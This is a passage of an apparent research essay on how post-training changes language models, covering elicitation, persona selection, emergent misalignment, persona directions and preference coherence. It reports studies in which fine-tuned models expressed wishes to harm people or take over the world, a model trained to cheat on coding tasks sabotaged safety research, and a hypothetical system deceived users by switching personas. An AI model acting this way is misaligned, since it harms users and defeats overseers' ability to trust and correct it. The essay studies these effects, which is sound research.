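Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the four models trained with reinforcement learning, and about 8% for the four fine-tuned ones. Venhoff and colleagues report 11%, which matches the average with QwQ-32B included. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while fine-tuning on another model's reasoning teaches it new ones. This agrees with the contrast Yue and colleagues found using pass@k.

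The conclusion about reinforcement learning is weaker for larger models on harder problems. On the two harder tests, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter hybrids recovered only about half of the gap. The other half could be due to new skills, timing too fine for a dozen categories to capture, or imperfect steering directions. All four base models also come from the Qwen2.5 family, which improved on mathematics even with random rewards, so their reasoning skills may be unusually easy to bring out.

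The conclusion about fine-tuning has a different weakness, because a low score could mean either that the base model lacks the reasoning steps or, as the researchers acknowledge, that they failed to find the right directions. Larger fine-tuned models had higher recovery, perhaps because their base models already had more of the steps.

### What the steering signals contribute

The thinking model contributes more to the hybrid than the timing of the steering. Each disagreement between the two models marks a token where the base model is about to depart from what a stronger model would write, which is close to pointing out possible mistakes as they happen. The steering directions were also learned from the thinking model's token choices.

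Venhoff and colleagues removed parts of the signal in two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, and averaged all results over GSM8K and MATH-500.

| Steering signal | Gap recovered, 1.5B | Gap recovered, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | About 77% | About 77% |
| Random directions, correct categories | −28% | −13% |
| Random token positions | −8% | 28% |

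Choosing categories at random reduced recovery to 20–28%. Recovery therefore depends on the learned directions, the choice of category and the choice of position, although steering at random positions still helped the larger model somewhat.

The signal probably doesn't contain the answers. The hybrids for models trained with reinforcement learning steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens. The directions are also the same for every problem, so they can't encode the answer to a particular one, and the base model has to do the calculation.

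Even so, a base model that needs a trained model to determine when it checks its work lacks an ability that the trained model has. This ability could be called a skill or the organisation of skills, depending on the definition. For the thesis, it counts as coordination, and the experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning improves coordination in mathematical reasoning. However, the base model never had to select when to take a step itself, and the experiment doesn't cover tool use or recovery from errors in an outside environment.

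### From representation to answer

Post-training can also change whether a model uses information it already has. *Represented but misread* compares models' answers with those of linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recover a fact from a model's internal states. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

The clearest case involves negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The models had to judge whether each statement was true. The measure is

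$$d' = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

where AUC is the chance that a model's score ranks a random true statement above a random false one, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Guessing gives a $d'$ of 0, and a negative value means that the model tends to rank the statements the wrong way round.

Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in all six base models. But the OLMo 2 base model's answers had a $d'$ of only 0.80, which means they ranked a true statement higher than a false one about 71% of the time. The Apertus base model's answers had a $d'$ of −0.88, or about 27%. A probe trained on ordinary statements also ranked negated statements the wrong way round, as it would if it registered whether the city and country belonged together and ignored the "not". The models' answers may have gone wrong for the same reason. Supervised fine-tuning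 raised $d'$ to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and to the maximum, 4.54, in Apertus.

In patching experiments, copying the fine-tuned model's states at layer 16 of 32 into the base model, for the tokens after the statement, completely repaired the answers in both models. From the middle of the network onward, the improvement was therefore mainly in the token positions where the model turns the statement into an answer.

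OLMo 2 is an exception in the earlier layers. At layer 12, the fine-tuned states of the statement itself transferred 82% of the repair, so fine-tuning had also changed how the model represented a negated statement. In the other models, the largest shares were 45% in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 needed no repair because they already judged every statement correctly.

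Post-training also made the models worse at judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Their $d'$ fell by an average of 0.34, although probes could still tell the texts apart. In Apertus, replacing only the base model's first eight layers with fine-tuned ones lowered $d'$ from 0.43 to −0.50, so the relevant changes were not confined to the last layers. But the complete fine-tuned model scored higher than this hybrid, at −0.04, so some of the hybrid's drop came from joining two different networks.

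In a more direct test of the idea, the OLMo 2 base model was fine-tuned on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 news texts labelled as human or AI. With correct labels, $d'$ on unseen news texts reached 4.28, compared with 0.13 when the labels were random. Probe results on the model's internal states over the texts themselves hardly changed. But on chat messages, the model trained with correct labels scored −0.58, worse than guessing. Its answers on those messages closely matched the output of a probe for AI-written *news* taken from the base model. Fine-tuning had taught the model to rely on a distinction it already represented, even for texts where that distinction was misleading.

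This is elicitation in a precise sense, because the information was already present and training changed its effect on the answer. But the finding concerns one-word judgments by models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, and reading out a fact is much simpler than ordering the steps of a software repair.

### Weaker prediction of other people's text

Post-training that helps a model respond as an assistant can make it worse at its original task, predicting text. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with versions tuned on human preferences. They measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average next-token loss, on nine collections of text. The tuned models were consistently worse at predicting the text, even when it came from conversations with assistants. Further training on each collection did not close the gap.

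Some loss on web text is almost unavoidable. If text follows a distribution $p$ and a model assigns probabilities $q$, the expected loss is

$$H(p) + \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

where $H(p)$ is the text's own unpredictability. A base model that already fits the text closely has little to gain from any change to $q$ and much to lose. The poor results on assistant conversations, and after further training, are more informative because they suggest that the tuned models had not merely moved from one kind of text to another.

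Li and colleagues propose that tuned models write long, coherent answers by following an "implicit blueprint". To do this, a model needs to be able to predict what it will write later, so it concentrates probability on certain phrases and builds the rest of the answer around them. In 100 answers by a tuned model to the same prompt, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in about 60 on average. Base models repeated phrases across answers much less, even when the researchers adjusted the sampling to make overall variety similar. When continuing their own text, tuned models gave their most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for base models.

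The repeated phrases show that tuned models write more predictably, but not that they plan ahead. Li and colleagues could also predict later tokens more accurately from the tuned models' internal states, but repetitive text is easier to predict whether or not a model plans ahead. Training that rewards a few successful phrasings could produce the same pattern.

Evidence from other models is less direct. The two Mistral-7B models used to test dictionary transfer differ in the same way. The base version has a loss of 1.51 on general text and the chat version has a loss of 1.70, which is about 21% higher perplexity. In the newer models in *Represented but misread*, post-training made the scores for human and AI authorship much more extreme. This is consistent with probability becoming more concentrated, but it doesn't measure how well the models predict ordinary text. Li and colleagues studied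 models tuned on preferences, so their results don't show how much general predictive ability a model loses when it is trained mainly on verifiable rewards.

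## How one persona becomes the default

Preference-tuned models may predict other people's text poorly because post-training teaches them to write mainly as one character. If the base model can already simulate whole characters, as in the persona selection model, post-training can select one and refine it without having to assemble an agent from separate skills.

### From imagined authors to persona selection

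Working out who wrote a text makes it easier to continue. *LLMs roleplay characters* gives the example of an email that moves a board meeting to Thursday, asks everyone to read the attached accounts, and breaks off in a sentence about marketing costs. The writer is probably an executive's assistant who wants a quick meeting and may be worried about awkward questions. Guessing this makes the next words easier to predict, so training to reduce next-token loss tends to produce networks that make such guesses.

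The training documents for Andreas's small encyclopedia network never named their authors, but halfway through a document, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without star ratings. One of its 4,096 neurons came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and its value could be used to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed that neuron at a very high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews.

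In 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus developed a similar idea in the essay "Simulators". The essay distinguishes the simulator, the network that continues the text, from the characters in the text. The network is like the laws of physics, which govern what people do but don't have people's aims.

Marks and colleagues named this idea the "persona selection model" in February 2026, though they don't claim to have originated it. They call the simulated characters personas. In their example, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. The model has David write a lukewarm reference. To continue the story plausibly, it needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

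A base model can also play an assistant before post-training if its prompt includes a few examples, as in URIAL. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2021 with fourteen sample conversations. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training makes this character, "the Assistant", more knowledgeable and helpful, but that the network is still simulating it. They accept that post-training can add abilities, such as using the exact syntax for calling Anthropic's tools. They don't claim that the Assistant is fully consistent, because post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants and the conversation affects which one appears.

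The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *the void* that people chose most of the Assistant's notable qualities early on, perhaps without much thought, and that models filled in what was left unspecified. One early choice was Anthropic's 2021 goal of an assistant that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". On this account, post-training did not simply select a finished Assistant from the training data. Little is publicly known about how companies now refine the character. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026) calls the subject largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026.

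Marks and colleagues list desirable traits that are rare in fiction, including comfort with being switched off and with having no lasting memory. Giving the Assistant these traits is more like writing a new character from familiar parts than picking an existing one, so selecting an agent and assembling one differ in degree.

### Selection as updating on evidence

Marks and colleagues describe post-training as a series of updates to hypotheses about the Assistant. For each training example, they ask which character would give this response to this prompt. Let $h$ be a persona, $x$ the prompt and $y$ the response. If the prompt alone says nothing about the persona, Bayes' rule gives

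$$P(h \mid x, y) = \frac{P(h)\,P(y \mid x, h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(y \mid x, h')}$$

Suppose only two personas are possible, a careful engineer with a probability of 99% and a saboteur with a probability of 1%. In each training example, a user asks for ordinary code and the response contains a security hole the user did not request. The engineer would write such a hole 2% of the time and the saboteur 50% of the time, so each example multiplies the odds of the saboteur by 25. Suppose also that the saboteur would answer an unrelated medical question harmfully 30% of the time, and the engineer 0.1% of the time.

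| Training examples | Probability of the saboteur, hole not requested | Chance of a harmful medical answer | Probability of the saboteur, hole requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 1 | 20% | 6% | 1% |
| 2 | 86% | 26% | 1% |
| 3 | 99.4% | 30% | 1% |

In the last column, the prompt asks for insecure code, perhaps to use in a computer security class. Both personas would supply it equally often, so the response is not evidence of which one wrote it.

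The medical answers get worse even though no training example mentioned medicine, because the same hidden character answers every question. The formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same form, with $e^{R/\beta}$ in place of $P(y \mid x, h)$. But it treats each prompt separately and lacks the persona view's shared character, so it predicts no effect on unrelated questions.

The comparison with Bayes' rule is loose. A network has no explicit list of personas, and gradient descent changes the weights in whatever way lowers the loss. Marks and colleagues think the strictest version, in which fine-tuning only updates on evidence, is somewhat too strong given the results so far.

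### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. The broad misbehaviour did not appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues report the same pattern at Anthropic, where training Claude to cheat on programming tasks led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. They found that asking for the cheating during training removed the wider effect, and they compare this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

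Harmless behaviour can spread too. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, began answering other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and gave the number of American states as 38. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. This is hard to explain as the strengthening of a practised response, but it makes sense if the model learned a fact about a character and then used it to play the part.

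Some explanations of emergent misalignment don't involve personas. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses one by Wyse and colleagues, who attribute the effect to the fine-tuned model following instructions more closely and reading hostile intent into prompts. In their tests, changing the prompt strongly affected the fine-tuned model but not the original model or one trained on secure code.

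Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested whether narrow training produces a consistent character. They fine-tuned six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, each on a different kind of harmful data, and asked each copy 350 questions, ten times each. They then showed each copy a description of an aligned AI system, which behaves as its developers intend, and one of a misaligned system, and asked which fitted it better. They also showed it one of its own answers beside an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give.

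| Fine-tuning data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten runs | Recognised its own very harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports and bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% | 88–99% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% | 14% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% | Mostly rejected them |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% | Mostly rejected them |

All six models behaved badly. The first three described themselves accordingly, but the other three always identified as aligned. A test on Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar split. In a preliminary analysis of the Qwen models' internal states, the direction that tracked harmful behaviour was almost unrelated to the one that tracked self-description, so training can apparently change one more than the other.

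Weckauff and colleagues conclude that narrow training doesn't produce a single coherent villain. They also point out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be. A defender could reply that a deceptive character would do harm and claim to be good, as the last three models did. But then the theory fits both an honest villain and a lying one, so it needs a way to predict which kind of data will produce which.

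Fine-tuning may also weaken a model's ability to play different characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gave models questionnaires to answer in various roles. After harmful fine-tuning, the models chose extreme ratings more often, and their answers varied more when they were asked the same question repeatedly in the same role. In Qwen3-235B, the internal differences between roles also varied along fewer dimensions than in the original model or one fine-tuned on harmless data. These results suggest that training can also blur the distinctions between personas, whereas pure selection would change only how likely each one is.

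### Traits and roles inside the network

If post-training selects a character, the network should contain directions (patterns of internal activity) that distinguish characters, and changing them should change behaviour. In Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, Chen and colleagues found such directions for evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Adding a direction strengthened the trait, and subtracting it weakened the trait. Instructions, examples in the prompt and fine-tuning also changed activity along these directions, which suggests that prompting and training change a model's character partly through the same mechanism.

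Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controlled emergent misalignment. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents, so the misaligned model was using a representation also used to describe bad people in ordinary text.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant itself in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their method had four steps:

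1. They listed 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and hive, and wrote five instructions for each. Every role answered the same 240 questions under each instruction, which gave 1,200 responses per role.
2. Another language model checked how fully each response expressed the role, and the researchers discarded those that did not.
3. They averaged the network's internal states over the remaining responses to get one vector per role. A role that a model sometimes played only in part could have a second vector.
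4. They looked for the directions along which these vectors differed most, known as principal components.

The largest component ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to ones such as reviewers and consultants. It was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default Assistant was close to one end. If the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, it was only 0.03 from the end, while on the other leading components it was at least 0.27 from either end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis directly as

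$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar{h}_r$$

where $\bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}}$ is the average internal state when the model behaves normally, and $\bar{h}_r$ is the average for each of $R$ fully played roles.

Pushing a model's states away from the Assistant end made it more likely to stop identifying as an AI and claim to be the person it was playing. Stronger pushes often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

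To test whether the axis exists before post-training, the researchers ran the post-trained Gemma model's responses through its base version and repeated the analysis. The main components were nearly identical in the two models. This shows that the base model can tell the roles apart when it reads them, but not that it would write them equally well. Steering provides some evidence about writing. Steering base models along the same axis promoted helpful human characters, such as consultants and coaches, and suppressed spiritual ones. The base models therefore seem to have had what post-training needed to build the Assistant, though not necessarily the finished character.

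The same caution applies to *Whether, Not Which* (2026), which found that classifiers could detect emotion in a text equally well from the internal states of base and post-trained models. The paper presents this as direct support for persona selection. But a model needs to represent emotion to predict ordinary stories, whether or not post-training selects a persona. Like the transfer of features between base and chat models, the result shows that post-training reuses representations, but not that these representations form whole characters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* distinguishes finding a direction that predicts and controls behaviour from showing that a model carries a disposition into situations that were not in its training data.

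Some ordinary conversations can also draw models away from the Assistant persona. In simulated conversations, Lu and colleagues found that programming and other practical requests kept models near the Assistant end of the axis, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved them away from it. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged a distressed simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the model's internal states within a normal range along the axis prevented this, and across their tests it reduced harmful responses without lowering the models' abilities. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant's region. This is mixed evidence for a stable persona, the second sense of unity, because the models have a clear default but do not always stay in it.

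### What does the acting?

When a trained assistant pursues a goal, the goal might belong to the simulated character or to the network that simulates it. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the network runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program, and has no goals of its own. *Hopeful hypothesis, the Persona Jukebox* similarly compares the network to a jukebox that plays whichever record someone chooses. At the other end, the network is a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction that internet cartoons draw behind a friendly mask. On that view, the network has alien goals and plays the Assistant only when doing so serves them.

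Between these extremes, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between personas. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to keep users engaged, which could switch personas when it estimates that the user is getting bored. The system as a whole would pursue engagement even if none of its personas cared about it.

Their second example concerns deception. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives users even though neither character is lying. A search for dishonest traits in the characters would therefore find nothing.

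Post-training concentrates on the Assistant's turns, so how a model continues text outside the chat format provides some evidence about these views. Given a request for a poem about cats with no chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as though it were part of a programming notebook. Marks and colleagues say this is typical and counts against strong versions of the shoggoth view, because a network with goals of its own would presumably pursue them outside conversations too.

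There are exceptions. In one experiment, the user's message said that a coin flip would decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid, and broke off before giving the result. The model had to continue the user's words. In one version of the message, with heads standing for the preferred task, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It showed the same bias across many of the 50 versions, while its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. So post-training had affected more than the Assistant's own speech. Each view can explain the result:

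| View | Explanation of the coin flip |
|---|---|
| Neutral simulator | The Assistant's traits have leaked into other text |
| Story with an implied author | The model has learned to predict stories in which events suit the Assistant |
| Network with its own aims | The network has acquired preferences like the Assistant's |

*Clement Dumas's Shortform* suggests that the simulator powers the Assistant but the Assistant also has some power over the simulator. A comment on the jukebox idea objects that a persona could control the underlying model only with outside access, such as the ability to run commands and change its own weights. The coin flip doesn't require such access, because post-training changed weights that the network uses for every speaker, so the Assistant's preferences could affect the user's words without the Assistant doing anything. A character can also influence later text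 by speaking, because its words become part of the text the model continues. Dumas mentions stories in which a character writes in a magic book and the words then steer the plot.

None of this settles where the goals are. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect them to belong mostly to personas: post-training may teach relatively little that is new, and adapting an existing character is an easy way to fit the training data. Both reasons weaken if reinforcement learning grows much larger or moves into work unlike anything a human character would do, such as running hundreds of factories at once. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and their impression, which is not based on measurement, is that their theory did not become less useful.

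### Bad simulation and the problem of testing

Claude Haiku 4.5's contradictory answers about whether 3 + 5 = 8 seem to count against the persona view, since few human characters would reverse themselves twice over a simple sum. Marks and colleagues reply that the model is poorly simulating a plausible Assistant. It may have learned that the Assistant is knowledgeable but also tends to answer "No" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions. These conflicting traits might make its answers inconsistent, just as contradictory stage directions might confuse an actor's performance.

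They compare the reply to a story character's claim that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not know the right temperature, or may have used the number for something unrelated to the character, such as a coded message. Only the last possibility would count against the persona view. They argue that strings of apparent nonsense that make a model comply with harmful requests likewise disrupt the simulation, much as alcohol affects an author.

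This defence is reasonable in single cases, but if humanlike behaviour supports the theory and unhumanlike behaviour shows only that the simulation failed, no behaviour counts against the theory. To avoid this, researchers need to measure separately how well the model can simulate a person. If it can write a story in which a teacher answers the same sum correctly and consistently, it can simulate a consistent person, and the contradiction needs another explanation. The defence also implies that such errors should become rarer as models get better at simulating people in general. If the errors persisted in models that wrote convincing characters everywhere else, they would be evidence against the theory.

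Emergent misalignment raises a similar problem, because most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones. Suppose the earlier example has three personas: a careful engineer at 90%, a careless one at 9% and a saboteur at 1%. If the careless engineer leaves a security hole 25% of the time and the saboteur 50%, ten examples of insecure code raise the saboteur's probability to about 99%. If both leave holes 50% of the time, the saboteur's probability never rises above 10%, however many examples there are. The theory predicts some increase in malice in both cases, but the size of the increase depends on numbers that its supporters have not specified.

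Researchers could get those numbers from the base model before any fine-tuning. They could give it conversations in which an assistant inserts a security hole, and measure how much this raises the probability of harmful answers to unrelated questions. They could repeat this for financial, medical and legal advice, then predict which models will become most harmful after fine-tuning and which will describe themselves as harmful. The six datasets that Weckauff and colleagues used would make a good trial, because the models fine-tuned on them described themselves so differently. A failed prediction would then count against the theory, instead of leading researchers to redescribe the character.

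### Many characters, scattered skills

The persona view and the scattered-skills view partly answer different questions, namely whose behaviour the model imitates and what the model can do while imitating it. A base model might represent an expert programmer's aims and manner but rely on a patchwork of narrow rules for the programmer's arithmetic, much as a novelist can write a convincing surgeon without being able to operate. A base model has many characters or many partial skills, depending on the view, but both views agree that it has no single mind.

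They do conflict over whether anything is organised before post-training. If a base model can keep a character's beliefs and wishes consistent throughout a story, it already has some goal coherence within that story, though not across documents. In that case, the claim that pre-training leaves only unorganised parts is too strong for goals, even if it holds for long programming tasks.

Selection also has a limit that helps separate the two views. Let $s_h$ be the probability that a model completes a task when it simulates persona $h$. Its overall success rate is

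$$\sum_h P(h)\,s_h \le \max_h s_h$$

so changing the probabilities of the personas can never make the model better than its best existing persona. If it simulates three programmers equally often, and they fix a certain bug 10%, 30% and 50% of the time, its overall success rate is 30%. Perfect selection would raise that to 50%. A rate of 70% would require new skills or better coordination of the old ones.

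MiMo-V2.5 repaired about twice as many bugs after post-training, though under a different scaffold. Selection alone could explain all of the difference only if the base model could already simulate programmers who fix as many bugs as the finished model does. Qin and colleagues did not vary the programmer's character in their tests, so we don't know whether it could. Some of what looks like poor coordination might also be part of the character the base model is simulating. A base model that gives up after a failed test might be unable to revise its work, or it might be simulating a programmer who gives up. Running the same base model on the same bugs, with a log that describes the programmer as patient and experienced, would help to distinguish the two.

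## Tests of whether a post-trained model acts as one agent

Goal coherence, the third sense of unity, requires a model's preferences to fit together and guide what it does. A model could play the same character in every conversation and still have conflicting preferences. Researchers have mostly tested whether the preferences fit together, by asking finished models to choose between outcomes.

### Fitting a utility function to choices

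A utility function gives every outcome a number, and an agent with that function prefers whichever outcome has the higher one. No such function can describe preferences that go in a circle, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested how well utility functions describe the choices of 23 language models:

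1. They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%."
2. They showed the model two outcomes and asked which state of the world it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". They asked in both orders and usually repeated each prompt ten times.
3. An algorithm picked the next pairs to ask about, favouring outcomes that seemed close in value or had appeared in few comparisons.
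4. They fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$.

The fitted model predicts that the language model will choose $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. If the means are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.25, the model should choose $x$ about 80% of the time. The better these predictions match choices left out of the fitting, the more coherent the preferences.

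The fit improved steadily with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with the 25% expected if choices were random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results.

However, a model can have transitive preferences without having goals, for example by always picking the longer description. Another test by Mazeika and colleagues makes such a simple rule unlikely. They wrote 20 scenarios in which a starting state leads to a good or bad ending with a stated probability. For example, working hard might lead to a promotion. Larger models tended to value the starting states according to the endings they led to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by having hard work make a promotion less likely.

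The models listed for most of the experiments are all chat models, so these results don't show that post-training made the preferences coherent. Larger models had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is due to overlapping pre-training data. If they are right, the models' goals are partly organised before post-training.

A coherent set of preferences may also belong to a character the model is playing rather than to the whole network. When Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump.

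### When the format changes the answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. The researchers reversed the order of the response options or asked for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

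Mazeika and colleagues had run similar checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and found that utilities stayed highly correlated when they changed the language, phrasing or option labels, or put long software logs before the question. The two findings are compatible. If reversing the options raised every answer by 0.15, the average would move by more than the difference between countries, but the ranking would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect.

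The two teams disagree more directly about whether GPT-4o values people's lives differently by country. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from forced choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparisons for the same 11 countries. GPT-4o again favoured some countries when the response scale had four points and no middle option, but it chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

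One possibility is that GPT-4o has a slight but steady leaning, which appears only when it has to choose. The exchange rates could then make the leaning look much larger than it is. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of $N$ lives in country $X$ with

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

If two countries have the same slope $a$, one life in country $Y$ is worth $e^{(b_Y-b_X)/a}$ lives in $X$. Suppose $b_Y$ exceeds $b_X$ by 0.23, which is small when utilities run from about −3 to 3. One life in $Y$ is then worth 1.6 lives in $X$ if the slope is 0.5, and ten if the slope is 0.1.

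Alternatively, post-training may have taught GPT-4o to give the diplomatic answer whenever one is available. The neutral answers would then show what the model has learned to say about human lives, but would be a poor guide to how it would divide medical supplies between two countries.

Forced choices create a related problem when a model has no preference. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o chose whichever came first, but it consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues argue that always picking the first option is how the model expresses indifference, and averaging over both orders improved the fit of their utilities. Averaging removes the position effect from the results, but an agent that sees its options in only one order would still be subject to it.

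### From stated choices to actions

Mazeika and colleagues also tested something slightly closer to behaviour by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is good evidence that the utilities describe more than a habit of answering "A" or "B". But the models were still only describing choices that had no consequences.

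Khan and colleagues tested language models on hiring decisions, which companies do delegate to such models. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked models to choose between the versions. The models' preferences depended on how they were asked. Asking for a reason before the rating changed the results substantially for letters that differed in long-term or short-term outlook, but hardly at all for letters that differed in attitudes to hierarchy. Asking the model to judge as a career coach instead of a hiring manager also mattered for some styles. They did not ask the models which style they valued, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models' hiring decisions matched their stated values.

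A direct comparison would measure stated preferences and choices of work in the same model. Researchers could ask an agent which of two bugs it would rather fix, then give it both bugs and enough steps to fix only one. If its choices matched its stated preferences across many pairs, those preferences would be guiding its actions. A mismatch would mean that the fitted utilities describe little beyond how the model answers questions about preferences.

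### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Another way to look for goals is to study a model's failures. An agent that consistently pursues the wrong goal should fail the same way each time, while a poorly organised one should fail in different ways. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this consistency by running the same model on the same task at least 30 times.

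For one software test, let $y_r$ be 1 if the model's code passes in run $r$ and 0 if it fails, and let $p$ be the share of the $R$ runs that pass. The average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(1-y_r)^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(y_r-p)^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much results differ from run to run. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. For a single test, the error is $1-p$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the error-incoherence is $p$, the pass rate. For several tests, it is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. In the table, the first three columns of numbers are averages per test.

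| Results | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, passed in 3 of 30 runs | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| One test, passed in 27 of 30 runs | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Ten tests, each passed in half the runs | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Ten tests, five always passed and five never | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same average score, so the measure captures something that pass@1 does not. But the first two rows show that a model can become much more reliable and much more "incoherent" at the same time.

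The base models that Qin and colleagues tested on whole bugs follow this pattern. The same calculation, with each bug as one test, gives an error-incoherence of about 5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and about 13% for the far more capable Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base. The weaker model looks more coherent because it fails on most bugs on every attempt.

### Longer tasks and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repair and questions about AI safety. In every case, error-incoherence was higher on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Asked one open-ended safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in nearly every run, which is hard to explain if it had a fixed goal of staying switched on.

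Longer tasks are usually harder, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter runs on the same task, dividing them at the median length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent. However, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the questions could still explain this difference, because on many of them a long argument can make more answers look plausible than a short one can, whichever model is reasoning.

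In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with model size on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues got a clearer result from a toy problem. They trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The larger models learned to head for the lowest point sooner than they learned to follow a steady path to it. This resembles the gap between having skills and coordinating them, though the models learned by imitation and never received a reward for reaching the lowest point.

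Averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to their number but leaves bias unchanged. An agent usually can't average over repeated attempts, because it can't return the world to its earlier state and try each action again, so it has to notice and correct its mistakes as it goes. After a failed test, post-trained agents made valid new edits about twice as often as base models run with ASAP.

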